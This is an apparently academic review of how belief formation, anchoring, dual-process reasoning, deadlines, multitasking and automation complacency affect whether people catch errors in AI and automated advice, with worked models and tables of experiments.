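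Their other experiment measured what came to mind immediately after reading. People saw a face and read a statement about the person, for example that he thinks things turn out for the best, and then quickly decided whether a string of letters was an English word. They recognised a word like "optimist" faster if the experimenters had said the statement was true than if they had said it was false or had left its truth open. If people automatically believed whatever they read, an unlabelled statement should have sped up recognition as much as one labelled true.

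The difference between informative and uninformative falsehoods may matter for AI advice. A user who knows that "the estimate is unreliable for old houses" has no alternative to the estimate, while one who knows that "the estimate is usually too low for old houses" can infer that the true figure is probably higher. Hasson and colleagues' reasoning implies that a distracted user should be more likely to use the second kind of knowledge, though their experiments did not involve advice.

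People may also accept claims because they have no way to express doubt. In a 2016 experiment that Peters describes, Street and Kingstone showed viewers video clips of people lying or telling the truth, labelled each clip, and distracted some of the viewers with a tone. Viewers who later had to choose between "truth" and "lie" leaned towards "truth", but those who could also answer "unsure" did not. People using an AI tool with only "accept" and "reject" buttons might likewise accept claims they are unsure about.

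Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) had people learn statements from three fictitious sources. Hans was always right, Paul was always wrong, and Fritz was right half the time. People who knew this in advance were good at remembering which statements came from Hans and Paul, but much worse at remembering which came from Fritz. Peters takes this as evidence that people can leave open whether a statement is true. The result also suggests a problem for people who use AI, which is more like Fritz than Hans or Paul. If they forget which of their notes came from the AI, they can't apply what they know about its errors to those notes.

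The most direct challenge to Gilbert's result on the effect of load comes from *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018), which adapted the crime reports for French-speaking students in Brussels. In one experiment, 74 students heard the reports in two voices, one of which always gave false information, and half of them also counted forms of the verb *avoir* ("to have"). The false statements shifted their judgements of the criminals by 0.48 standard deviations with the counting task and 0.57 without it. Another experiment, with 43 students, closely followed Gilbert's original, with text on a screen and a search for the digit 5. The shifts were 1.35 with the search and 1.00 without it, a difference well within the range of chance.

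The distraction made the students worse at remembering both true and false statements, but it didn't make them especially likely to believe the false ones. Forty-three people are too few to rule out a modest effect of load on judgements, but an effect as large as the one found in 1993 should have been visible. Pantazi and colleagues suggest that young people may have become better at multitasking, but they put more weight on the finding that false statements influenced even students who weren't distracted.

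This suggests that quieter offices would not solve the problem. Pantazi and colleagues also found that false statements had less influence in a list than in a story. A chatbot's answer usually reads more like a story, with true and false sentences supporting one another, so its errors may be harder to discount than false claims in a list.

Researchers still disagree about Spinoza's theory. *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) tested the two theories with brain imaging and a "shell game" task, and reported evidence for Spinoza's. Peters objects to the older experiments because people might stay neutral about a claim while they can concentrate and accept it only when the load becomes too great. If so, results from busy people can't show what everybody does automatically. This matters less for AI advice than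 for philosophy, since a busy user ends up accepting the claim on either view.

### Stopping too soon, and never starting

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay too close to a starting value. One explanation is that people begin at that value, adjust it in the right direction and stop as soon as they reach something plausible. Amos Tversky and Kahneman illustrated this in 1974 by giving high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward by far too little.

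If a user starts from an AI's figure and stops adjusting early, she will end up too close to that figure. If she has already made her own estimate and starts from that, stopping early leaves her too close to her own figure, and her weight of advice will be low. Stopping early can therefore increase or decrease a distracted person's reliance on the AI, depending on which figure she had first.

People may not adjust this way when somebody else supplies the figure. According to Yudkowsky, most early experiments found more anchoring among distracted people. However, Epley and Gilovich found in 2005 that paying people for accuracy made them move further from starting values they had thought of themselves, but not from values an experimenter gave them. In 2010 Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson showed that payment could also make people move further from an experimenter's values if they were sure which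 way to adjust. This is another reason to expect that knowing an AI's estimates are too low is more useful than knowing only that they are unreliable.

In knowledge neglect, people fail to use a fact they know, so they never start to correct the error. In *Fact or Fake?*, Fazio gives the example of asking people how many animals Moses took on the ark. Many answer without noticing that it was Noah. Duke University undergraduates who later showed that they knew the right fact still missed the error in 41 per cent of questions like this.

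Users who know where an AI goes wrong can also fail to use that knowledge. A lawyer may know what kinds of citation chatbots invent and still miss one because she is reading for the argument. People's goals as they read seem to affect whether they use what they know. Salovich (2022), in *Evaluative Mindsets and the Influence of False Information*, describes a 2020 study in which Brashier and colleagues asked people to rate statements for either interest or accuracy. Repetition normally makes a false statement seem truer, and it did for people who had rated interest. Rating accuracy prevented this effect, but only for statements that people generally know to be false. Judging accuracy prompted people to use what they knew, so it didn't help when they lacked the relevant knowledge.

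### Objections to the two-process picture

The bat-and-ball puzzle provides the strongest evidence against a simple version of dual-process theory. In seven studies published in 2019, Bago and De Neys had people give a first answer against a deadline while holding something else in memory, and then a second answer with no time limit. Many of the people who ended up with the right answer, 5 cents, had given it straight away, though nearly all of them should have started with 10 if right answers came from slow correction. In an earlier experiment, De Neys and colleagues had found that people who answered 10 cents were less confident than on a similar puzzle without the trap, so even they seemed to have some sense that something was wrong.

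Keith Stanovich, a leading defender of the theory, replies that people can detect a mistake only if they have learned the relevant rule, and that a well-practised rule can produce the right answer quickly. De Neys still distinguishes intuition from deliberation. In his model, a question can prompt several quick answers, and people begin to deliberate when two of them are about equally strong. By this account, a user who vaguely remembers a warning may feel no conflict when she reads a confident AI answer, while one who has repeatedly been misled may feel it at once.

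Other critics doubt that there are two kinds of thinking. Melnikoff and Bargh argued in 2018 that the features people associate with each kind don't reliably go together. For example, an experienced driver changes gear on purpose but with hardly any effort. In 2011 Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued that intuitive and deliberate judgements can follow the same rules, and that people choose among these rules partly according to how much capacity they have. Evans and Stanovich (2013) answered that speed and effort are only typical features, and that the need for working memory defines the slower kind. If using what one knows about AI errors takes working memory, then load should interfere with it, whether the mind has two systems or one with limited capacity.

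A more serious problem is that the theory doesn't specify which shortcut people will take. "The computer is usually right" is a quick rule, but so is "chatbots make things up", and a hurried user could follow either. Defenders can fairly respond that which rule comes to mind first depends on what a person has learned, and that other theories have to explain this. But then dual-process theory alone can't predict whether pressure will make people rely more on an AI.

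Gilbert's account is more specific, because it implies that people will accept a claim. Mandelbaum supports it with a study in which people answered a personality questionnaire while music played. Those who had to pick out the piano notes agreed with more of the statements than those who just heard the music. But agreeing with a statement about oneself is very different from taking advice.

Cornelius applied the theory to automation in the 2015 thesis on firing decisions. Participants who had the error-free machine's advice answered faster and made fewer mistakes than those without it, which Cornelius interpreted as quick thinking. But when they made the wrong choice, they took longer than people without the machine. This fits the idea that accepting the advice was the quick response and that some people rejected a correct answer after thinking longer. Long response times can also reflect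 indecision. Either way, slower thinking does not always improve decisions, especially when the advice is good.

### When practice makes doubt quick

Sometimes people reject a false claim without apparent effort. In 2009 Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann repeated Gilbert's procedure with claims about the real world, such as "Soft soap is edible". Peters reports that distraction did not lead people to accept claims that contradicted something they firmly believed. In another experiment, people saw a three-word sentence one word at a time, for 300 to 600 milliseconds each, and had to judge the spelling of the last word. They were quicker and more accurate when a correctly spelled word completed a true sentence, or a misspelled word completed a false one, than when spelling and truth didn't match. They had evidently registered whether the sentence was true, although nobody had asked them to.

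This seems to conflict with the finding that students overlooked Moses. A likely explanation is that Moses and Noah are similar figures, while soap is nothing like food. Many AI errors resemble the Moses question. An invented court case has a plausible name, court and year, so it may not look odd even to someone who knows the law. The user needs to have learned to react to something else, such as the presence of any citation in a chatbot's answer.

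Research on visual search suggests that such learning requires consistent targets. In 1977 Shiffrin and Schneider had people look for certain letters among other letters, called distractors. When the targets were always the same, people learned to spot them almost automatically after a couple of thousand trials. When letters kept switching between target and distractor, practice helped much less. When the researchers then swapped the targets and distractors for people who had trained on a fixed set, those people did worse than they had as beginners.

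Users could therefore learn to apply what they know about an AI's errors quickly if the weak spot has a visible sign, the sign nearly always calls for the same response, and they meet it often and find out each time whether the AI was right. The paralegal's handwritten changes meet the first condition because she can see them at a glance. They don't fully meet the second, because the AI gets seven in ten contracts with handwritten changes right. She could still develop a habit of looking more closely at those contracts, which would be safer than a habit of rejecting the summary. If an update moves the weak spot, the habit will be slow to fade.

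### Predictions that data can test

A small model makes it clear what the theory predicts about AI advice. Let r be the chance that slower thinking takes place, and a the chance that the quick response is to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong. When slower thinking does take place, let G be the chance that the person accepts good advice and B the chance that she accepts bad advice. Then

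follows right advice = (1 − r) × a + r × G

follows wrong advice = (1 − r) × a + r × B

difference = r × (G − B)

Suppose that G is 0.9 and B is 0.2, and that load cuts r from 0.8 to 0.4. These invented figures give the following results for a user whose quick response is usually to accept and for one whose quick response is usually to reject:

| Quick response | Load | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Difference |
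|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of the time | Low | 90% | 34% | 56 points |
| Accepts 90% of the time | High | 90% | 62% | 28 points |
| Accepts 10% of the time | Low | 74% | 18% | 56 points |
| Accepts 10% of the time | High | 42% | 14% | 28 points |

Load nearly doubles the share of wrong advice that the accepting user follows. It slightly lowers that share for the rejecting user, but she also follows much less of the right advice. Only the first pattern fits the common belief that pressure increases reliance. For both users, load halves the difference between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, because *a* cancels out of the last equation. Whether this difference shrinks under load is therefore the better test of the theory, and an experiment that reports only how often people followed wrong advice could miss the effect.

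Load should have less effect on users whose quick responses have improved with practice. If a user responding quickly already accepts right advice 50 points more often than wrong advice, load reduces the overall difference in acceptance only from 66 points to 58. An experimenter who finds no drop at all should check that the difference was sizeable without load, because load can't reduce people's use of what they know about the AI's errors if they never used it.

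A drop could mean that people had become unable to think the matter through, or that they had decided checking was no longer worth the effort. Offering more money for right answers would help to separate these explanations. People who chose not to check should start checking again, while people whose working memory is full should improve much less, unless they neglect the second task to free up attention.

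## What deadlines do to reliance on AI

If people need slow thinking to use what they know about an AI's errors, a deadline should make them worse at telling its good advice from its bad. Many researchers have made the simpler prediction that people who are short of time will follow the machine more often. Experiments since 2009 have tested this in tasks ranging from spotting targets for a simulated drone to estimating how much of a tissue sample is tumour. Some found more reliance under a deadline, others found no change, and a few found less reliance.

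### Experiments in which reliance rose

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, varying the aid's reliability and the time available. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. The researchers suggested that time pressure might stop people from ignoring good automation.

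*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Rice and Keller in which operators who had enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed the aid and did at least as well as it would have. Tunstall and Rice then found that this benefit is smaller when targets are easy to find, presumably because people who can see the target for themselves gain little from advice.

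An improvement in average accuracy can hide an increase in mistakes under some conditions. Suppose an aid is right 95 per cent of the time overall but only 60 per cent of the time in fog. An operator who knows this checks its advice in fog, but she sometimes second-guesses it on clear days too. If a deadline makes her follow the aid everywhere, her average may rise because she stops second-guessing it on clear days, even though she makes more mistakes in fog.

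Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) measured overreliance directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants played doctors to sick aliens and had to work out the best medicine for each alien from its symptoms and its own set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, always with a short reason. Overreliance was the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that a participant followed.

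In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers on the screen. One timer counted down the session. The other allowed 60 seconds for each alien puzzle, turned orange and then red, and kept counting into negative numbers, so it hurried people without cutting them off. When the recommendation appeared together with the puzzle, overreliance was 41 per cent without timers and 59 per cent with them (p = 0.008). When people had to answer before they saw the recommendation, overreliance was 36 per cent without timers and 44 per cent with them, which Swaroop and colleagues call a marginal increase. Among people who got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles with no recommendation, overreliance was slightly lower with timers, at 44 per cent compared with 50 per cent without them.

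The 18-point rise did surprisingly little harm. The AI gave imperfect advice on 40 per cent of puzzles, so hurried people accepted about seven more poor recommendations per 100 aliens. On a scale where the best medicine earned 1 and the second-best 0.5, their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. Their time per alien fell from 76 seconds to 41, so they earned about 1.1 points a minute, compared with 0.6 for people without timers. Hurried people without AI scored 0.51. When time is valuable and a poor choice does little harm, it can be reasonable to accept more bad advice in order to work faster.

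In the smaller experiment, 159 people each worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown first was 51 per cent in the untimed blocks and 56 per cent in the timed ones, which was not a reliable rise (p = 0.13).

The participants described above were all doing an unfamiliar task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience. These participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a judgement that can affect whether a later DNA test is reliable. Two weeks later they did it again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

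Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised version of the weight of advice:

normalised weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper that appears to report the same experiment, gives 0.49 and 0.55, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

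The countdown did not increase the number of harmful switches. A switch was harmful if an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25 per cent, the level that one DNA test requires, and the expert moved to the wrong side after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. Experts made 19 such switches in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 in 280 without it.

Something other than reliance could also explain the rise in the weight of advice. Suppose a pathologist estimates 20 per cent in the first round and 25 per cent in the second, ignoring the AI's estimate of 40 per cent. The formula gives 5 ÷ (15 + 5), or 0.25, although she gave the advice no weight. Hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, which could raise the measure by itself. Since everyone had the AI in the second round, the study could not measure how much estimates drift without it.

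Two other studies give less direct evidence that time pressure increases reliance. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with automated advice. They caught fewer of the advice's errors when they had 12 seconds per decision instead of 25. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) found that people planning simulated military strikes used the automation more often as time grew short, though their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. More frequent use does not show that they accepted more of the automation's output.

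### Cognitive surrender, with and without a timer

A larger experiment with a chatbot found no rise in how often people followed wrong advice. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "System 3" as reasoning that an AI does outside the brain and that a person can draw on at will. They distinguish two ways of using it. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, and keeps thinking about the whole. In cognitive surrender, the person adopts the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

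In the first study, 359 participants answered seven questions like the bat-and-ball problem. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on any question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always confidently. Participants with access opened the chat on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong.

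In the second study, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per question and the rest had as long as they liked. The chatbot was unavailable for one randomly placed question.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Answered correctly, chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
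| Answered correctly, no chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The second and third rows cover only questions on which people opened the chat. If they opened it equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, then without a time limit they opened it and followed its answer on about 40 per cent of all the questions it got wrong, and with a 30-second limit they did so on about 36 per cent.

The timer lowered accuracy a great deal, so it certainly created pressure. It also seems to have affected people's use of good advice more than their use of bad advice. People without a limit followed right advice about 6 points more often than wrong advice, while people with 30 seconds followed it about 5 points less often. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered questions as wrong, so some of the wrong answers may have come from people who opened the chat and then ran out of time. Dual-process theory predicts that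 time pressure would make people worse at sorting good advice from bad, but the change was not statistically reliable (p = 0.10). Even people without a limit showed little of this ability, so the timer could not reduce it much.

This study does not prove that time pressure increases cognitive surrender, though Shaw and Nave say nearly that about one of their analyses. That analysis pooled their studies and looked at questions on which people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. It compared people who took the wrong answer (surrender) with people who rejected it and answered correctly (offloading). Time pressure multiplied the odds of surrender relative to offloading by 3.19 (95 per cent interval 1.03 to 9.88).

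Most of this change came from people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer. Time pressure cut correct rejections by about 12 points, to 6.2 per cent of these cases. Failed rejections, in which people rejected the chatbot's answer but still didn't get the question right, rose by about 8 points, to 13.8 per cent. The share who accepted the chatbot's answer rose by only about 4 points. The deadline mainly prevented people who doubted the chatbot from finding the right answer themselves.

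"Surrender" also implies more than the experiments measured. Shaw and Nave would count it as surrender even if someone thought hard about a question, reached the tempting wrong answer alone and then found that the chatbot agreed. The chatbot's planted errors were the mistakes that such questions invite, so some people who "followed" it would have given the same answer without it.

The third study replaced the timer with rewards and feedback. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for participants without rewards or feedback, and followed right advice slightly more often (92.2 against 87.6 per cent). They followed right advice about 35 percentage points more often than wrong advice, compared with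 8 points for the others.

The improvement with money and feedback shows that many people could judge the chatbot's answers better than they usually did. It's unclear which of the two made the difference, and the feedback could also have taught people that the chatbot made mistakes. Even with both, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Nobody had rewards and a timer together, so the improvement might disappear under a deadline.

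### Experiments with no increase, or a decrease

Studies of luggage screening are further evidence against a general rise in reliance. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images. Participants uncovered each image a piece at a time with the mouse, which showed how much they had searched. Some had 5 seconds per image and others 10. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time indicated beforehand whether the bag contained a threat.

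In Rieger and colleagues' study, people screening bags for weapons were right 90.4 per cent of the time with 10 seconds and 83.7 per cent with 5. Those with less time stopped searching harmless bags earlier, after uncovering less of the image, and missed more weapons. But the researchers found no sign that they depended on the aid more than the others did. Participants had little reason to depend on it, since they were right 88.3 per cent of the time on their own and 86.3 per cent with it.

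A 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, which Salatino and colleagues also describe, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray and tested aids of high and low reliability. When the advice came before the image, the shorter limit hurt performance whether or not people had an aid. When the advice came after people had inspected the image, the shorter limit hurt only those without an aid. If the shorter limit had made people accept a highly reliable aid's advice more consistently, it should have improved overall performance, but it did not in either case.

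Later papers interpret this study differently. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as an example of time pressure reducing reliance, while Salatino and colleagues take it, along with Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, as a sign that time pressure may increase overreliance. Overall performance can't be used to tell which interpretation is right, because it depends on both how well people search and how often they follow the aid.

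In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search a simulated medical image for target letters. Time pressure made unaided people worse at detecting the targets, but not people with a highly reliable aid. People searched less when they were hurried and also when they had the aid, which the researchers interpret as following the aid without checking it thoroughly. Yet people with the aid always did worse than the aid alone, so they were still overruling it at the wrong times.

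Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, come closest to measuring whether a deadline makes people worse at sorting good advice from bad. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people do only slightly better than chance. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong on half the reviews. Participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer, but those in the time-pressure condition had to answer within 30 seconds.

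The study looked at cases where a person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, so she should switch, and cases where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong, so she should keep it. Among people who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT with each verdict, time pressure significantly reduced how often they made the right choice in each kind of case.

Greater reliance on the AI explains only part of this result. Haduong and Smith say that hurried people relied on the AI more, and one participant reported going along with it in the timed cases. That fits the poorer resistance to bad advice but doesn't explain why people also passed up more of the good advice. Across all the groups, the researchers' statistical model linked time pressure to poorer resistance to bad advice but showed no clear effect on the use of good advice. The evidence that pressure made people worse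 at telling good advice from bad is therefore strongest in the group that saw ChatGPT's explanations.

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately shortened the time people had to form a first answer and the time they had to consider the AI's suggestion. The tasks were spatial reasoning and estimating counts. People were less likely to follow the suggestion when they had less time to consider it. The effect of shortening the time for the first answer depended on the task.

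Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with either 4 or 15 seconds per decision and with or without AI advice. They report no effect of time pressure or AI advice on how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible when hurried, at 70.8 instead of 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. Time pressure could still have changed how much they relied on the AI, because they could follow it more in some scenarios and less in others without changing the total number of attacks.

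The main results compare as follows:

| Experiment | Task | Time allowed | Result with less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Simulated drone targets | Less or more | More reliance |
| Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people | Logic puzzles, advice first | 60-second timer or none | Overreliance 59%, not 41% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people | Logic puzzles, own answer first | 60-second timer, then 20 seconds to revise, or none | Overreliance 44%, not 36% (marginal) |
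| Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people | Logic puzzles, advice first | 60-second timer switched on and off | Overreliance 56%, not 51% (not reliable) |
| Rosbach and colleagues, 28 people | Tumour cell estimates | 10 seconds or no countdown | Weight of advice 0.54, not 0.48; harmful switches unchanged |
| Shaw and Nave, 485 people | Reasoning questions, optional chatbot | 30 seconds or no limit | Followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, not 74.6% |
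| Rieger and colleagues, 45 people | X-rays of luggage, advice first | 5 or 10 seconds | No sign of more reliance |
| Haduong and Smith, 302 people | Fake reviews, own answer first | Bonus within 30 seconds or no limit | Sorted advice worse when it came with ChatGPT's explanations |
| Cao and colleagues | Spatial reasoning and counting, own answer first | Less time before or after the advice | Less time to consider advice reduced reliance; less time for the first answer had mixed effects |

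### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from whether people see the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer. People who stop adjusting early stay near their starting point, so a deadline should favour whichever came first, the advice or their own answer. In the larger experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, overreliance was about the same in both orders without timers. With timers, it was 59 per cent when advice came first and 44 per cent when it came second (p = 0.04).

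In practice, the experts in the pathology experiment also got the AI's advice first, even though they had already made their own estimates. They had made those estimates two weeks earlier and probably remembered few of them. When they saw an image again, the AI's figure was on the screen before they had formed a new estimate.

Answering first takes longer, though. When timed, people in the alien task spent 55 seconds per puzzle if they answered first and 41 if the advice came first, with similar accuracy. The extra time may have helped some of them more than others. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues found that the half of participants who overrelied most were about 55 per cent accurate on hard puzzles under time pressure when the advice came first, and 70 per cent accurate when they answered first.

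Order can't be the whole explanation, because Rieger and colleagues also showed advice first and found no increase in reliance. Their aid performed no better than the participants. They point out that the earlier studies that found more reliance used much stronger time pressure, which might have forced people to depend on the aid.

The time it takes to use the advice also matters. The alien doctors had a recommendation in front of them and could accept it with a click. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat, ask and read the reply, all within 30 seconds, and they consulted the chatbot slightly less often when hurried. Cao and colleagues' result fits this too, because people who already have an answer can keep it without doing anything more, but they need time to read the suggestion and decide that it is better before changing their answer.

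Deadlines can also change how far people move toward the AI's answer without changing how often they do so. Suppose the true tumour percentage is 15, a pathologist first says 20 and the AI says 60. With a weight of advice of 0.25, she ends up at 30, an error of 15 points. With a weight of 0.5, she ends up at 40, an error of 25 points. Rosbach and colleagues would count one harmful switch in either case, because both answers are above 25 per cent. In their experiment, the average error in harmful switches was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. With only 19 switches in each group and errors that varied widely, this difference could easily be due to chance.

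A deadline also weakens people's own judgement, which can make overreliance appear to rise when reliance hasn't changed. Take a screener who never looks at the aid. If she is right 90.4 per cent of the time, she will agree with about 10 per cent of its wrong verdicts by accident, since a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If hurry lowers her accuracy to 83.7 per cent, she will agree with about 16 per cent of them. A researcher who counted agreement with wrong advice would find a rise of more than half in a person who ignored the aid completely. (This assumes that she and the aid don't tend to err on the same bags.)

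It can also be sensible to rely more on AI when a deadline weakens one's own judgement. In the alien task, people without AI scored 0.66 with no timers and 0.51 with them, while the AI's advice would have earned 0.70 either way. Someone who couldn't tell its good advice from its bad would therefore lose, on average, 0.04 by ignoring it without timers and 0.19 with them. The same reasoning applies to Shaw and Nave's participants, whose unaided accuracy dropped from about 47 to 33 per cent under time pressure, while the chatbot was right about half the time. But they didn't follow it more often, so people don't always rely more on an adviser when a deadline makes their own judgement worse.

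The effects of a deadline can outlast it. In the smaller alien experiment, people who had worked with timers kept working quickly after the timers were removed. In the untimed blocks, those who saw advice first took an average of 48 seconds per puzzle. In the larger experiment, people who never had timers took 76 seconds and people who always had them took 41. The untimed blocks were therefore a poor measure of unhurried work, although the five-minute blocks may also have hurried people. This habit could explain why switching the timers on and off had little effect on overreliance. It also suggests that people who have been rushing may not return to careful checking as soon as they have more time.

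People can also rush when they don't need to. Without a time limit, Haduong and Smith's participants took about 30 seconds per review, so a 30-second limit should have barely affected the average person. But with the limit, they finished in about 20 seconds, leaving ten seconds they could have used to consider the AI's verdict.

### What participants knew about the AI's errors

None of the researchers whose procedures are described here in detail taught participants where the AI tended to go wrong. Rieger and colleagues told people that the aid might miss a threat or raise a false alarm and that they should decide for themselves whether to follow it. Haduong and Smith gave people two practice reviews, one with right advice and one with wrong advice, to show them that the AI could err. People who get such a general warning learn that checking may be worthwhile, but not which cases to check.

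In some of the experiments, the AI had no particular weak spots for participants to learn. Swaroop and colleagues chose the AI's errors at random, apart from making its first two recommendations correct, and Shaw and Nave randomly varied which questions the chatbot got wrong. These experiments can test whether hurried people still examine each answer, but not whether they still use what they know about an AI's weak spots.

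The luggage aid's alarms were less reliable than its all-clears, though the researchers didn't point this out. In every 60 bags, half of which contained a weapon, it raised 8 false alarms and missed 1 weapon. It therefore flagged 37 bags and was wrong about 8 of them (22 per cent), and it cleared 23 and was wrong about 1 (about 4 per cent). A screener who knew this could have spent less time on cleared bags and more on flagged ones. Participants learned only their overall score after each block, so they had little chance to work this out.

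The pathology experts faced a more realistic weak spot. Rosbach and colleagues had trained their AI on one collection of breast cancer images, then used it on images from that collection and two others, including one of bowel cancer. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, which the researchers attribute to differences between the collections. The experts gave poor advice less weight than good advice, but it still pulled their estimates towards the AI's. Their training had covered the task and the screen layout, so they had to judge each AI estimate by looking at the cells, sometimes in ten seconds.

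## Multitasking, interruptions and checks that are hard in themselves

The pathologists who had ten seconds for each tissue image had no other task to do at the same time. Many people check an AI's output while another job is waiting, which takes some of the attention the check needs. A check can also be hard in itself, even without distractions or a deadline, because it requires holding several facts in mind and comparing them. Researchers have mostly studied competing tasks in simulated cockpits and hard checks in simulated medical work. The cockpit studies generally found that load makes people miss more of a machine's errors, but the main medical experiment did not find this.

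### Watching a machine while flying a plane

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people spend four 30-minute sessions in a simple flight simulator. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

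After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were catching far fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, which means watching an automated system less closely than one should. People who only had to monitor the routine, with no steering or fuel to manage, caught failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability changed.

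Neither the extra tasks nor the machine's steady reliability was enough to cause the problem alone. People whose machine varied in reliability had the same extra tasks and did much better, perhaps because they sometimes saw it perform badly and so kept checking it.

People can monitor poorly even when monitoring is their only task. In a simulated, partly automated car, people watching for hazards got worse at it over a 40-minute drive, and also did worse when the watching was more demanding.

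### How attention moves away

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on such failures and explains them in terms of attention. In their account, a person has several tasks, one of them automated. A manual task soon goes wrong if she neglects it, but the automated one usually runs correctly without her. She therefore shifts attention to the manual tasks, and shifts more of it if she is very busy or the automation has been reliable.

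A person can withdraw attention from an automated task in two ways. She may look at the underlying information less often and so miss the evidence of a failure. She may also look at the evidence without taking it in, or discount it because the machine has already given an answer. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as separate problems, overlap because both involve this loss of attention.

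Most of the time the machine is right, so her neglect does no harm and she learns that she can look even less. If she notices a failure, she trusts the machine less and watches it more closely for a while. But she may not notice one for a long time because, like the paralegal who stops checking after a lucky run, she checks too little to catch the errors.

The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it. By this account, people can remember what they know about a machine's errors but stop using it, because they no longer see the evidence that would remind them.

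But looking less isn't always a mistake. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who divides her attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the machine fails. To show complacency, an experimenter first has to work out how often a person should look, which depends on the same quantities as the rule for a single check.

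### Fewer looks and less trust

*Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust* (Sato, Islam and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2018 experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues. Students kept a moving target in place with a joystick while monitoring a set of gauges, helped by a warning light that was right 70 per cent of the time. When the joystick task got harder, the students looked at the monitoring display less, but they also trusted the warning light less. This differs from what the word complacency suggests, which is that people look away because they trust the machine.

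Load may have lowered the students' trust, which then made them look at the monitoring display less. Sato and colleagues suggested that looking less might instead have lowered their trust. On this account, busy students put the joystick first and saw too little of the light's performance to form a good opinion of it. Sato and colleagues gave 40 students either a strict or a lenient target for the joystick task, and expected load to affect trust less in the lenient group. But load lowered trust in the light's performance only in the lenient group.

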